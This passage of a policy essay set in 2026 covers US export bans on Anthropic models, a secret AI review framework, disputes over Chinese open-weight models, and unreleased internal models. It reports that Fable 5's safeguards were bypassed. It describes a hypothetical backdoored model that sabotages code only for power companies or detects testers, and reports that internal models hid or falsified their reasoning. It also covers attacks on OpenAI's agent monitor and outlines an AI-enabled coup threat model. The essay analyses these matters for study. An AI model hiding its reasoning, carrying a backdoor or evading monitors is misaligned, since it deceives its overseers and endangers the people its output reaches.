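A week later the government lifted the ban, and Legion dropped the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that an agency had shut down a commercial service "without warning, without evidence, and without process". As in Daniel Bernstein's case, the government backed down before a court could settle the matter, so it could still try to impose similar restrictions.

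The lawsuit came from a customer, Legion, rather than from Anthropic, which knew far more about the evidence. Anthropic had openly criticised the order on 12 June, but by the time Legion sued, the company was thanking the administration for its partnership. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another matter, so it was not afraid of lawsuits in general. But it needed officials to restore its best products, and negotiation was probably the quickest way to persuade them. In the 1990s, software sellers kept quiet about the encryption rules for a similar reason.

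### The government's case

The government gave no detailed reasons in public, but the letters and press reports show most of its argument. Lutnick warned Dario Amodei of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or get them through somebody else, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published by iTnews.

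Anthropic had itself described the abilities that worried him, saying that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 ran on the same model, and hundreds of millions of people could use it. Within three days of its release, officials learned that researchers had got past one of its safeguards. CyberScoop reports that the Amazon study convinced officials that worse breaches were about to follow. Anthropic had also said that someone would probably find a way round all the hacking safeguards eventually.

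There is a good case for acting at once in such a situation. A foreign intelligence service that discovered a serious gap would keep it secret and use it. Officials who spent months consulting the public would have told every attacker that there was a gap to look for. Judge Warren's argument about the hydrogen bomb article also applies, because Anthropic could switch a model back on after a mistaken ban, but nobody could recover stolen military plans.

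The worldwide ban also makes more sense given how easily spies could have evaded one limited to Chinese and Russian users. A Chinese intelligence officer, for example, could have used Fable 5 through an account in Singapore or a front company in Cyprus.

Some outsiders thought Anthropic had brought the ban on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, said that a company that calls its product a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to how officials imposed the ban. It wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

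### How much danger did the ban remove?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tested could write the one piece of exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from the previous year. Anthropic described the flaws as minor and previously known.

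If these results are right, the abilities in the report added almost no risk, because Chinese intelligence officers could have got the same help from a Chinese model throughout the 18-day ban. But accounts of the report differ. Mayer Brown, relying on press coverage, describes a method that gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws. CyberScoop writes that the abilities in the report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

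The tests came from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, and they cover only what the Amazon researchers had found. Officials could reply that they were worried about the next breach, which might unlock abilities that no weaker model had. Neither the company's results nor the repair that ended the dispute rules this out. The new classifier blocks the reported technique, but Anthropic still expects people to find others. If the danger of a worse breach justified the ban on 12 June, most of that danger remained on 30 June.

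The government may have decided that it had overreacted, it may have valued Anthropic's promises of early access and cooperation more than the repair, or it may have had intelligence that it could not reveal. Outsiders cannot tell which. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be awkward for the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of the researchers' views.

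The ban on Mythos 5 is harder to explain than the ban on Fable 5. Anthropic protected Mythos 5 mainly by vetting the few organisations that used it, so a gap in Fable 5's safeguards was not evidence that any of them had misused Mythos 5 or given a spy access. The ban also took the model away from people who were using it to repair important software. The government seems to have accepted some of this, because it let selected organisations have Mythos 5 back four days before it lifted the ban on Fable 5.

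Kahn reports suspicions that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon later labelled it a supply chain risk. This history makes the suspicion reasonable, but it is weak evidence of what officials were thinking on 12 June. The government also lifted the ban fairly quickly. Dean Ball, a critic of the ban, said he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of concern for national security. It would have been easier to tell if the government had published its reasons.

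### Access by nationality

If Anthropic had been able to check passports, it could have kept Fable 5 running for American citizens. An American criminal could then have used the model, but a Canadian programmer, a British government tester and a German engineer at Anthropic's office could not have. Nationality is a crude way to judge who is dangerous, though a company can at least verify it, unlike a person's intentions.

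Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A bank with 50,000 employees might have to keep a list of who may open which chatbot, and a private customer might have to upload a passport before asking a question. The AI company would then hold a record linking the customer's legal identity to everything they asked, which is a serious problem for anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous. A determined spy could probably get around the controls by borrowing an American's account.

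Developers may accept this drawback because a company that knows its users' nationalities can respond to the next such letter by cutting off only foreigners, while one that doesn't has to cut off everyone. The June order may therefore lead to identity checks even though the government never asked for them.

Five Democratic U.S. senators warned on 3 August that allies and customers would turn to Chinese models if Washington could cut off American ones without notice, though they accepted that the administration may have been responding to real dangers (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, pointed out that the same bureau was allowing the sale of advanced AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds. Those sales are hard to reconcile with the export ban if the ban was meant to keep AI capabilities from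 Chinese intelligence.

### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, the day the government partly relented on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to offer the model to everyone, but gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" on social media. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), federal officials vetted the organisations that got access.

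OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. About two weeks after the announcement, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary system had become voluntary in name only. No official had to threaten OpenAI, because the company had just watched the government switch off a competitor's best model. The think tank, which is on the left, fears a president could use such power to favour friends. For example, officials could secretly approve one political party, but not the other, for early access to a new model before an election.

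Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, and companies sometimes agree to a safety request because they think it reasonable. OpenAI was also more open about the request than it needed to be. Still, its customers waited for a model that the company had been ready to sell, and they could not read the government's reasons or appeal to anyone. Unlike a friendly request, a formal refusal of a licence would at least have given OpenAI a decision to challenge in court.

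### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. The order had classified the test and the threshold but not the framework, so many people had expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official said the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

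On 4 August officials presented the document to invited companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies had to rely partly on memory. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. Other companies did not know what was in it, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* points out that it is hard for a firm to volunteer for a review without having seen the terms.

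The public knows about the framework's contents only from people who attended. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. One person described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limited staff access and detailed logs of who used it.

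The framework excludes open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them after their release. The 2025 rule on weights had a similar exemption. This one may have a practical reason, since many open-weight models come from China and their developers would probably not volunteer. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering adding open-weight models later.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers fear that rules written with a few large companies will suit those companies. Their absence from the meetings does not prove that the rules are unfair, and many of them build models too weak to be covered. But a growing small company needs to know when it will reach the threshold, whereas its larger competitors can ask officials they already know.

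On 9 September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that officials may have to withhold some parts for security. Earlier that month the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

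Meanwhile Trump and six large developers had announced a public pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they announced no way to enforce it. Outsiders can read this pledge, unlike the framework, but cannot hold anyone to it.

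### Secrecy that protects a test and secrecy that prevents a challenge

Some of this secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its test, a developer could avoid review by training a model to do badly on it, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the agency considers most serious. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some secrecy about the test may be unavoidable. But the NSA could keep the questions secret and still tell developers what the test covers, who grades it and how to appeal, as schools do with exams.

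The administration kept back much more than the questions:

| What officials withheld | Reason to keep it secret | What outsiders cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks in the NSA's test | Developers could train models to evade it, and attackers could learn from it | Check whether it measures real danger |
| The threshold | A developer could aim just below it | Predict which models are covered |
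| The framework's procedures | Little, apart from some security details | Decide whether to take part, or notice unequal treatment |
| The standards for trusted partners | Little | Apply with any confidence, or contest a rejection |
| The evidence behind the 12 June letter | Details could help attackers until Anthropic had repaired the gap | Judge whether the ban was necessary or lawful |

There are strong reasons to keep the test secret, and there were strong reasons to keep the technical evidence secret until Anthropic had made the repair. The reasons are weak for the procedures and for the standards that partners must meet. Publishing how a company can appeal, for example, would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that classifying the criteria also removes the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards, so outside experts lose that chance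 to point out mistakes.

A secret test can be checked without being published. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres have security clearances and secure buildings, and take no money from AI developers. The government's standards institute, NIST, would publish criteria for trusted partners, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

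This would help catch technical errors. It would do less against abuse of power, because these centres depend on government contracts, many of them from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor who thought the NSA was treating a company unfairly would have to say so to an important customer.

The senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its standards, legal powers and appeals process, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked how it distinguishes an isolated gap in a model's safeguards from an ability that makes the model too dangerous to sell. An official could answer that question without revealing any of the test items.

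A court can also deal with secret evidence, as Judge Warren's court did in the hydrogen bomb case. Anthropic had no hearing before it switched off its models, and Legion's case ended before it got one. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to let a president restrict a model temporarily, provided the government discloses its action and the courts can review it. Under such a law, Lutnick could still have sent his letter on a Friday evening, but he would have had to explain it to a judge soon afterwards.

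## The 2026 dispute over banning Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, a month after the export ban kept foreigners from using two American models, officials in Washington were discussing how to stop Americans from using Chinese models. The best-known Chinese models are open-weight, so a ban would have to apply to files that anyone can copy and run at home.

### Senator Hawley's import ban

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and American technology shares fell sharply. On 29 January U.S. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. The bill would ban the import of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It would also ban exports of AI technology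 to China and joint AI research with Chinese universities and companies.

The bill defines technology broadly, as anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, including chips, hard drives, operating systems and any software made for AI. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, point out that its definition of AI covers search engines, weather forecasting models and, read literally, all software. They add that Chinese engineers have contributed code to PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks. An American company could therefore hardly build a model without using some Chinese work.

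Anyone who willfully broke the import ban would face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million under US export control law. People who broke it by accident could still face a civil penalty.

It is unclear whether the bill would have made it a crime to download a Chinese model's weights. Weights easily fit the bill's definition of technology, but it does not mention downloading or define "importation". If a court decided that importation includes downloading a file from a server in China, a programmer who knew about the ban and downloaded R1 anyway could have gone to prison. If she got the same file from a server in Virginia, she could have argued that she had imported nothing. She could also have kept any copy she already had, because the bill does not ban possessing or using a model. The Commerce Department would have had 90 days to write detailed rules, which might have settled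 the matter.

Senator Hawley's office described the aim as "cutting China off from American ingenuity". The bans on exports and joint research could serve that aim, but the import ban would restrict knowledge moving from China to the United States, as it does when an American downloads a Chinese model. The developer earns nothing from the download. Congress has not enacted the bill, which AGORA (2025), a database of AI legislation, lists as a proposal.

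### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released the open-weight model Kimi K3. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes K3 as the leader of a group of cheap Chinese models that are good at coding and have few guardrails. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) puts Chinese models at about 90% of the capability of an American model, at a lower price.

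Within days the press reported that the Trump administration was again considering restricting access to such models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), summarising an Axios story, reports that officials were weighing limits on government purchasing, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure on companies instead of an outright ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not export to without a licence. According to TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, the White House held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

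Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a company's models, but this is doubtful for open weights. The list controls what Americans send to a company, and downloading a model sends the company nothing. Americans can still download models from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, a Chinese company on the list. A listing might limit use of the models mainly by making companies' lawyers worry about legal risk.

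### Punishing distillation

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models, kept switching its means of access to avoid detection, and used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand (The Express Tribune, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is common in both countries (summarized in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

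Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days in total before K3 came out, so Moonshot could not have built most of K3 from Fable 5's answers. But late in training, developers can improve a model a great deal with fairly few distilled examples. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot also got past the safeguard Anthropic built into Fable 5 to catch distillation.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" that amount to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish foreigners who extract key features of closed American models, PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reported.

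The economic argument for such penalties is that copying discourages investment. CNAS's *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) estimates that American companies will spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year, and argues that they will struggle to earn it back if competitors can take the results and give them away. An article in Just Security argues that the government should use its sanctions powers because the companies' own technical defences have failed to deter Chinese developers.

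Distillation is also an ordinary way to build models. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, whose design largely follows the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Asia Times reports that the company began Inkling's later training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A law against distillation in general would therefore have applied to one of the few American open-weight models that could compete with Chinese ones.

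Bessent's narrower wording concerns large, secret operations. But it is far from settled that copying a model's answers is theft, because AI companies probably have no copyright in them. Sanctions let the government avoid this problem, because an official can list a company without first proving in court that it stole anything, and the evidence can stay secret. A penalty would not recall the weights of a model the company has already published.

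### The industry's letter

On 24 July, a group of companies led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. More than 200 companies signed. In *America's NIMBY Problem*, Sobolik complains that the signatories defended Chinese models without mentioning China.

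The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition, because many organisations can build on a model without paying to train one. The competition is real. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can choose among many models, were Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. But this competition will last only while someone keeps giving away models that are expensive to train. Two House committees reported in November that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and surviving with help from state funds.

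They also argue that open weights give customers control, because a business that runs its own copy keeps its data and does not depend on one supplier. The June export ban, for example, cut off the software company Legion LegalTech from Anthropic's best models overnight. But a business controls only the version it has. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered keeping its most advanced models from foreigners. An American company that wanted the next version might then be as dependent on its supplier as Legion was.

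The signatories' security argument is that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. This is a good reason to give defenders access, but it does not show that they need published weights. Eight of the eleven partners Anthropic named for Project Glasswing signed the letter, and they had been able to use a closed model to repair software since April. The argument is much stronger for defenders Anthropic did not choose, such as a small bank or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program.

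The letter also warns against relying on a few closed models, which can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 would have been such a failure if the company had not disclosed it. But if thousands of businesses run versions of one open-weight model, those versions may also share a flaw, and nobody can repair every copy.

The signatories admit that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They want the government to respond to "real and demonstrated harms" and avoid premature restrictions. Under this approach, as under NTIA's 2024 advice, evidence of harm may come too late.

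Many signatories would make money from the policy they recommend. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run downloaded models, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run them on, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in start-ups that use them. DoorDash, which also signed, was using Chinese models itself. OpenAI's and Google's support is harder to attribute to self-interest, because cheap open models compete with their main products. But signing committed them to little, since the letter does not ask anyone to publish a model.

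### Amodei's reply

Among the leading developers, only Anthropic declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about terrorists or hackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

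He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. The danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, because he thinks it cannot overtake the United States without them. These controls restrict building rather than publishing, but if they worked, Americans would also have fewer strong Chinese models to download. One way round such controls is to use chips in another country, as Moonshot allegedly did in Thailand. In November the Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres.

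Amodei wants action against large-scale distillation for the same reason. Copying a model this way takes much less computing power than training one from scratch, so it partly offsets the chip controls. He thinks distillation cannot put China ahead but can bring it within a few months of the American frontier.

Amodei also proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking risks, biological risks and misalignment (a model not doing what people intend). Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. The testing would have to include China, since a dangerous model can spread from any country. Amodei thinks the Chinese government might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

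Amodei most directly disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker needs to make one virus that spreads, perhaps from widely available materials. Defenders have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to millions of people, and a better model speeds up only some of that work. Even the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, which Amodei gives as an example of a fast response, was a huge operation. He presents the imbalance as a possibility to be tested, and the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners found no clear sign that the models of that time helped much.

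Software should be easier to defend, because one fix can protect every user who installs it. But maintainers of open-source software have been slow to fix the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, and attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it.

### Would Amodei's rules protect Anthropic?

Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting to restrict open models to protect its business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* also reports the complaint that the company is poorly placed to object to copying because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

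The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, because chip controls would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, a crackdown on distillation would make its models harder to imitate, and a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one. But Amodei rejected the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly, a ban on American businesses using cheap Chinese models, and he wanted the tests to cover closed models like Anthropic's. A policy can help a company and still be right, so critics need to show that the tests would be unfair or unnecessary.

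They might have a case, depending on how the tests treat safeguards. A tester might reasonably count Fable 5.2's classifiers in its favour, but people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The House committees estimated that removing them from Zhipu's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. So a sensible tester would judge an open-weight model by what it can do with its safeguards removed.

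An open-weight model could pass such a test if it was not dangerous to begin with. OpenAI's worst-case tests suggested this was true of gpt-oss. A stronger model might pass if its developer kept dangerous biology out of the training data. Amodei also mentions recent research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which may make open weights safer.

Hacking is a harder case, because a model that is very good at programming will probably also be good at breaking into computers. If a closed model and an open one were equally able to write exploits, the closed one might pass because of its filters, while the open one would fail. The same rule would apply to both, but it would keep the best programming models closed for as long as the danger lasted. That could be the right result if the models are that dangerous. It would also give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a protected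 market, which is a strong reason for someone other than those companies to set the threshold.

A regulator would also have to decide what to do about models that people can already download. If one of these can write dangerous exploits, blocking a second open-weight model of equal ability prevents little harm. If Moonshot refused to submit its next model for testing, American officials could only test it after publication or forbid American sites to host it. For that model, compulsory testing would become the kind of ban that Amodei opposes.

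### What the House committees found

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the results of a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared Chinese models to the network equipment that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE had sold cheaply to small American phone companies. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

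The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" and found that much use of Chinese models is hard to track, because anyone can download a model, rename it and build it into another product.

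Their most worrying evidence concerns hacking. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had refused to make generally available five months earlier. The government's standards institute, NIST, judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. If these assessments are right, withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders less than half a year before anyone could download a similar model and use it without a company monitoring them.

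Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees made 12 recommendations. The committees want the government to support American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically, and keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. These measures are far milder than Hawley's, and none would stop someone from running Qwen on a home computer.

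The committees also had classified briefings, and their report ends with a classified annex. Members of Congress can presumably use that annex to check the chairmen's reasoning, but a business deciding whether to replace a Chinese model cannot. The business can test the model, but it would learn little from tests about Zhipu's connection with the cyber forces of the Chinese army, which is the subject of one of the report's two public annexes.

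### What the government has actually done

The most definite restriction so far applies only to the government's own computers. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology. The order excludes national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Private use remains legal, according to Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026).

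The order is dated 24 July, the same day as the industry's letter, but the public did not see it until October. According to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), the department did not specify the security threats behind it. A government needs less justification for choosing its own software than for restricting anyone else's, but contractors that have to rebuild their products have good reason to ask what the danger is.

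China's Commerce Ministry condemned the order on 21 October. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry also objected to recent US sanctions on Chinese companies over "theft of trade secrets". The ministry's statement suggests that Washington had carried out at least part of Bessent's threat. But it does not name the companies or the legal basis, so it does not show that the sanctions were punishment for distillation.

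In November officials were discussing a rule that would require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a "name and shame" approach that would avoid new restrictions. Trump met President Xi Jinping that week and spoke warmly of China, so he also had diplomatic reasons to avoid a ban.

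| Measure | Effect on Chinese models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill | Bans importing them | Proposed, not enacted |
| DeepSeek order | Removes one company's products from civilian federal agencies | In force |
| Entity List | Restricts exports to the developer, not downloads | Zhipu listed; threats against others |
| Bill against extracting features of American models | Punishes developers, not users | Backed by a House committee in April |
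| Disclosure rule | Companies reveal that they use them | Under discussion in November |
| House committees' proposals | Bar them from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure | Recommendations only |

Congress has also been working on legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). If businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good, a better American model would probably persuade more of them to switch than a warning would.

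### Would a ban stop misuse?

A ban could reduce some misuse in the United States, because American law applies to the big hosting sites. A teenager who wanted to try an attack might give up if Hugging Face no longer offered the model.

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would not stop a serious attacker from getting one. He could use a foreign site, a friend's copy or one he had downloaded before the ban, and someone planning a crime is unlikely to worry about an import rule. Foreign attackers would not break the law by downloading the model. The House committees describe a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban would not have stopped these break-ins, and it would not stop similar attacks on American banks from abroad.

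Meanwhile, the ban would hinder the people defending those banks, because a security team needs to run K3 to learn what it can do to the team's network. Hawley's import ban has no exemption for such research, though the Commerce Department might have added one in its regulations. Britain's law against child abuse images similarly hindered honest testers.

There are better arguments for restricting Chinese models than preventing criminal misuse. A power company that builds one into its control systems may find it expensive to remove later, and may be exposed to flaws it does not know about. But a rule for power companies would address those risks without threatening hobbyists with prison.

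### What outsiders can learn from published weights

In some ways, Americans know more about Chinese open-weight models than about closed American ones, as critics of secrecy would expect. NIST could examine Zhipu's model without the company's permission, while most people have to rely on Anthropic's account of what Mythos 5.2 can do. CNAS (2026) reported in June that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Researchers could have found this through DeepSeek's online service, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test on exactly the same model, even if the company later changes its service.

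Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. Suppose a developer trains a model to write sound code for everyone except power companies, and to put a subtle flaw in theirs that the developer can exploit. A researcher with the weights could test the model a million times without the developer knowing. She could also study its internal calculations and compare it with earlier versions. But unless she thought to mention a power company, all million answers might be sound. The House committees warn that ordinary tests may miss differences of this kind in Chinese models. Their warning is a reason to develop better tests, but it isn't evidence that any of these models has such a flaw.

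The same trick would be possible in a closed model, and outsiders would be even less likely to find it. They could not inspect the weights, and the developer could recognise a tester's account and give it good answers. Access to the weights therefore helps outsiders find hidden behaviour, though inspecting them cannot prove that there is none. The training data would also help, but most developers of open-weight models do not release it.

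Somebody also has to test the version that people use. According to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*, Hugging Face has more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A company may have removed a fault from its copy or added one, and a test of the original would not reveal either change. Under the proposed disclosure rule, an Airbnb guest could learn that the assistant answering her questions is a version of Qwen, but not whether anyone outside Airbnb had examined it.

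## Models kept inside the companies, and laws that require disclosure

Anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it, but outsiders cannot even send a question to the strongest American models, because Anthropic and OpenAI let only their own staff use them. No law stops the companies from releasing these models, but so far they have chosen not to.

### What outsiders know about unreleased models

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report describing an internal model called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was using Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for programming, long autonomous tasks and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains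 exploratory models it never means to sell.

By November the gap between internal and public models seems to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests, staff had found the models difficult or even impossible to control. Companies have long monitored models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering or acting, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or made it misleading.

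Some of the companies' staff think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently and let everyone else benefit from products built with them, for example in science or mathematics.

Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how many had worked with the models. But the companies did not dispute the main points in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that it had delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security.

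Anthropic is right about this, because thieves can steal an internal model, an employee can misuse it, and the model itself can do damage. Mills attributes several serious incidents to unreleased models, including a break-in at Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, argued in January 2025 that testing models before release does not adequately manage their risks. In 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from another research group spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

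The public sometimes learns some of what these models can do. A mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, so people know that this version is extremely good at mathematics. But Anthropic chose to reveal that ability. If the model were also extremely good at planning a cyberattack, outsiders could not find out by questioning it. Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Mythos Preview even though few people could use it, but companies do not normally write one for a model they never offer to anybody.

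Releasing a model that its own developer cannot control would be reckless, so keeping such models internal may well be the safest choice for now. Keeping them internal also gives a few companies sole use of the most capable AI.

### How exclusive access could become political power

The most detailed account of where this might lead is by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider future AI that is better than the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

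1. Nobody can seize or hold power alone today. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and enough refusals can bring him down.
2. AI could do much of this work. A leader whose army and ministries ran on AI that obeyed only him would no longer need so many people's consent.
3. A few senior people in an AI company or a government could get the most powerful AI before anyone else. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large one.
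4. They could use this advantage to gain more power, for example by spying on opponents or winning control of military systems, until they were able to stage a coup.

Suppose the head of an AI company has an internal model that plans better than any general and hacks better than any spy agency. Before a disputed election, he secretly offers the president the use of it. The legislators and judges who would normally restrain the president have no comparable model, and they don't prepare because they don't know the president has this one.

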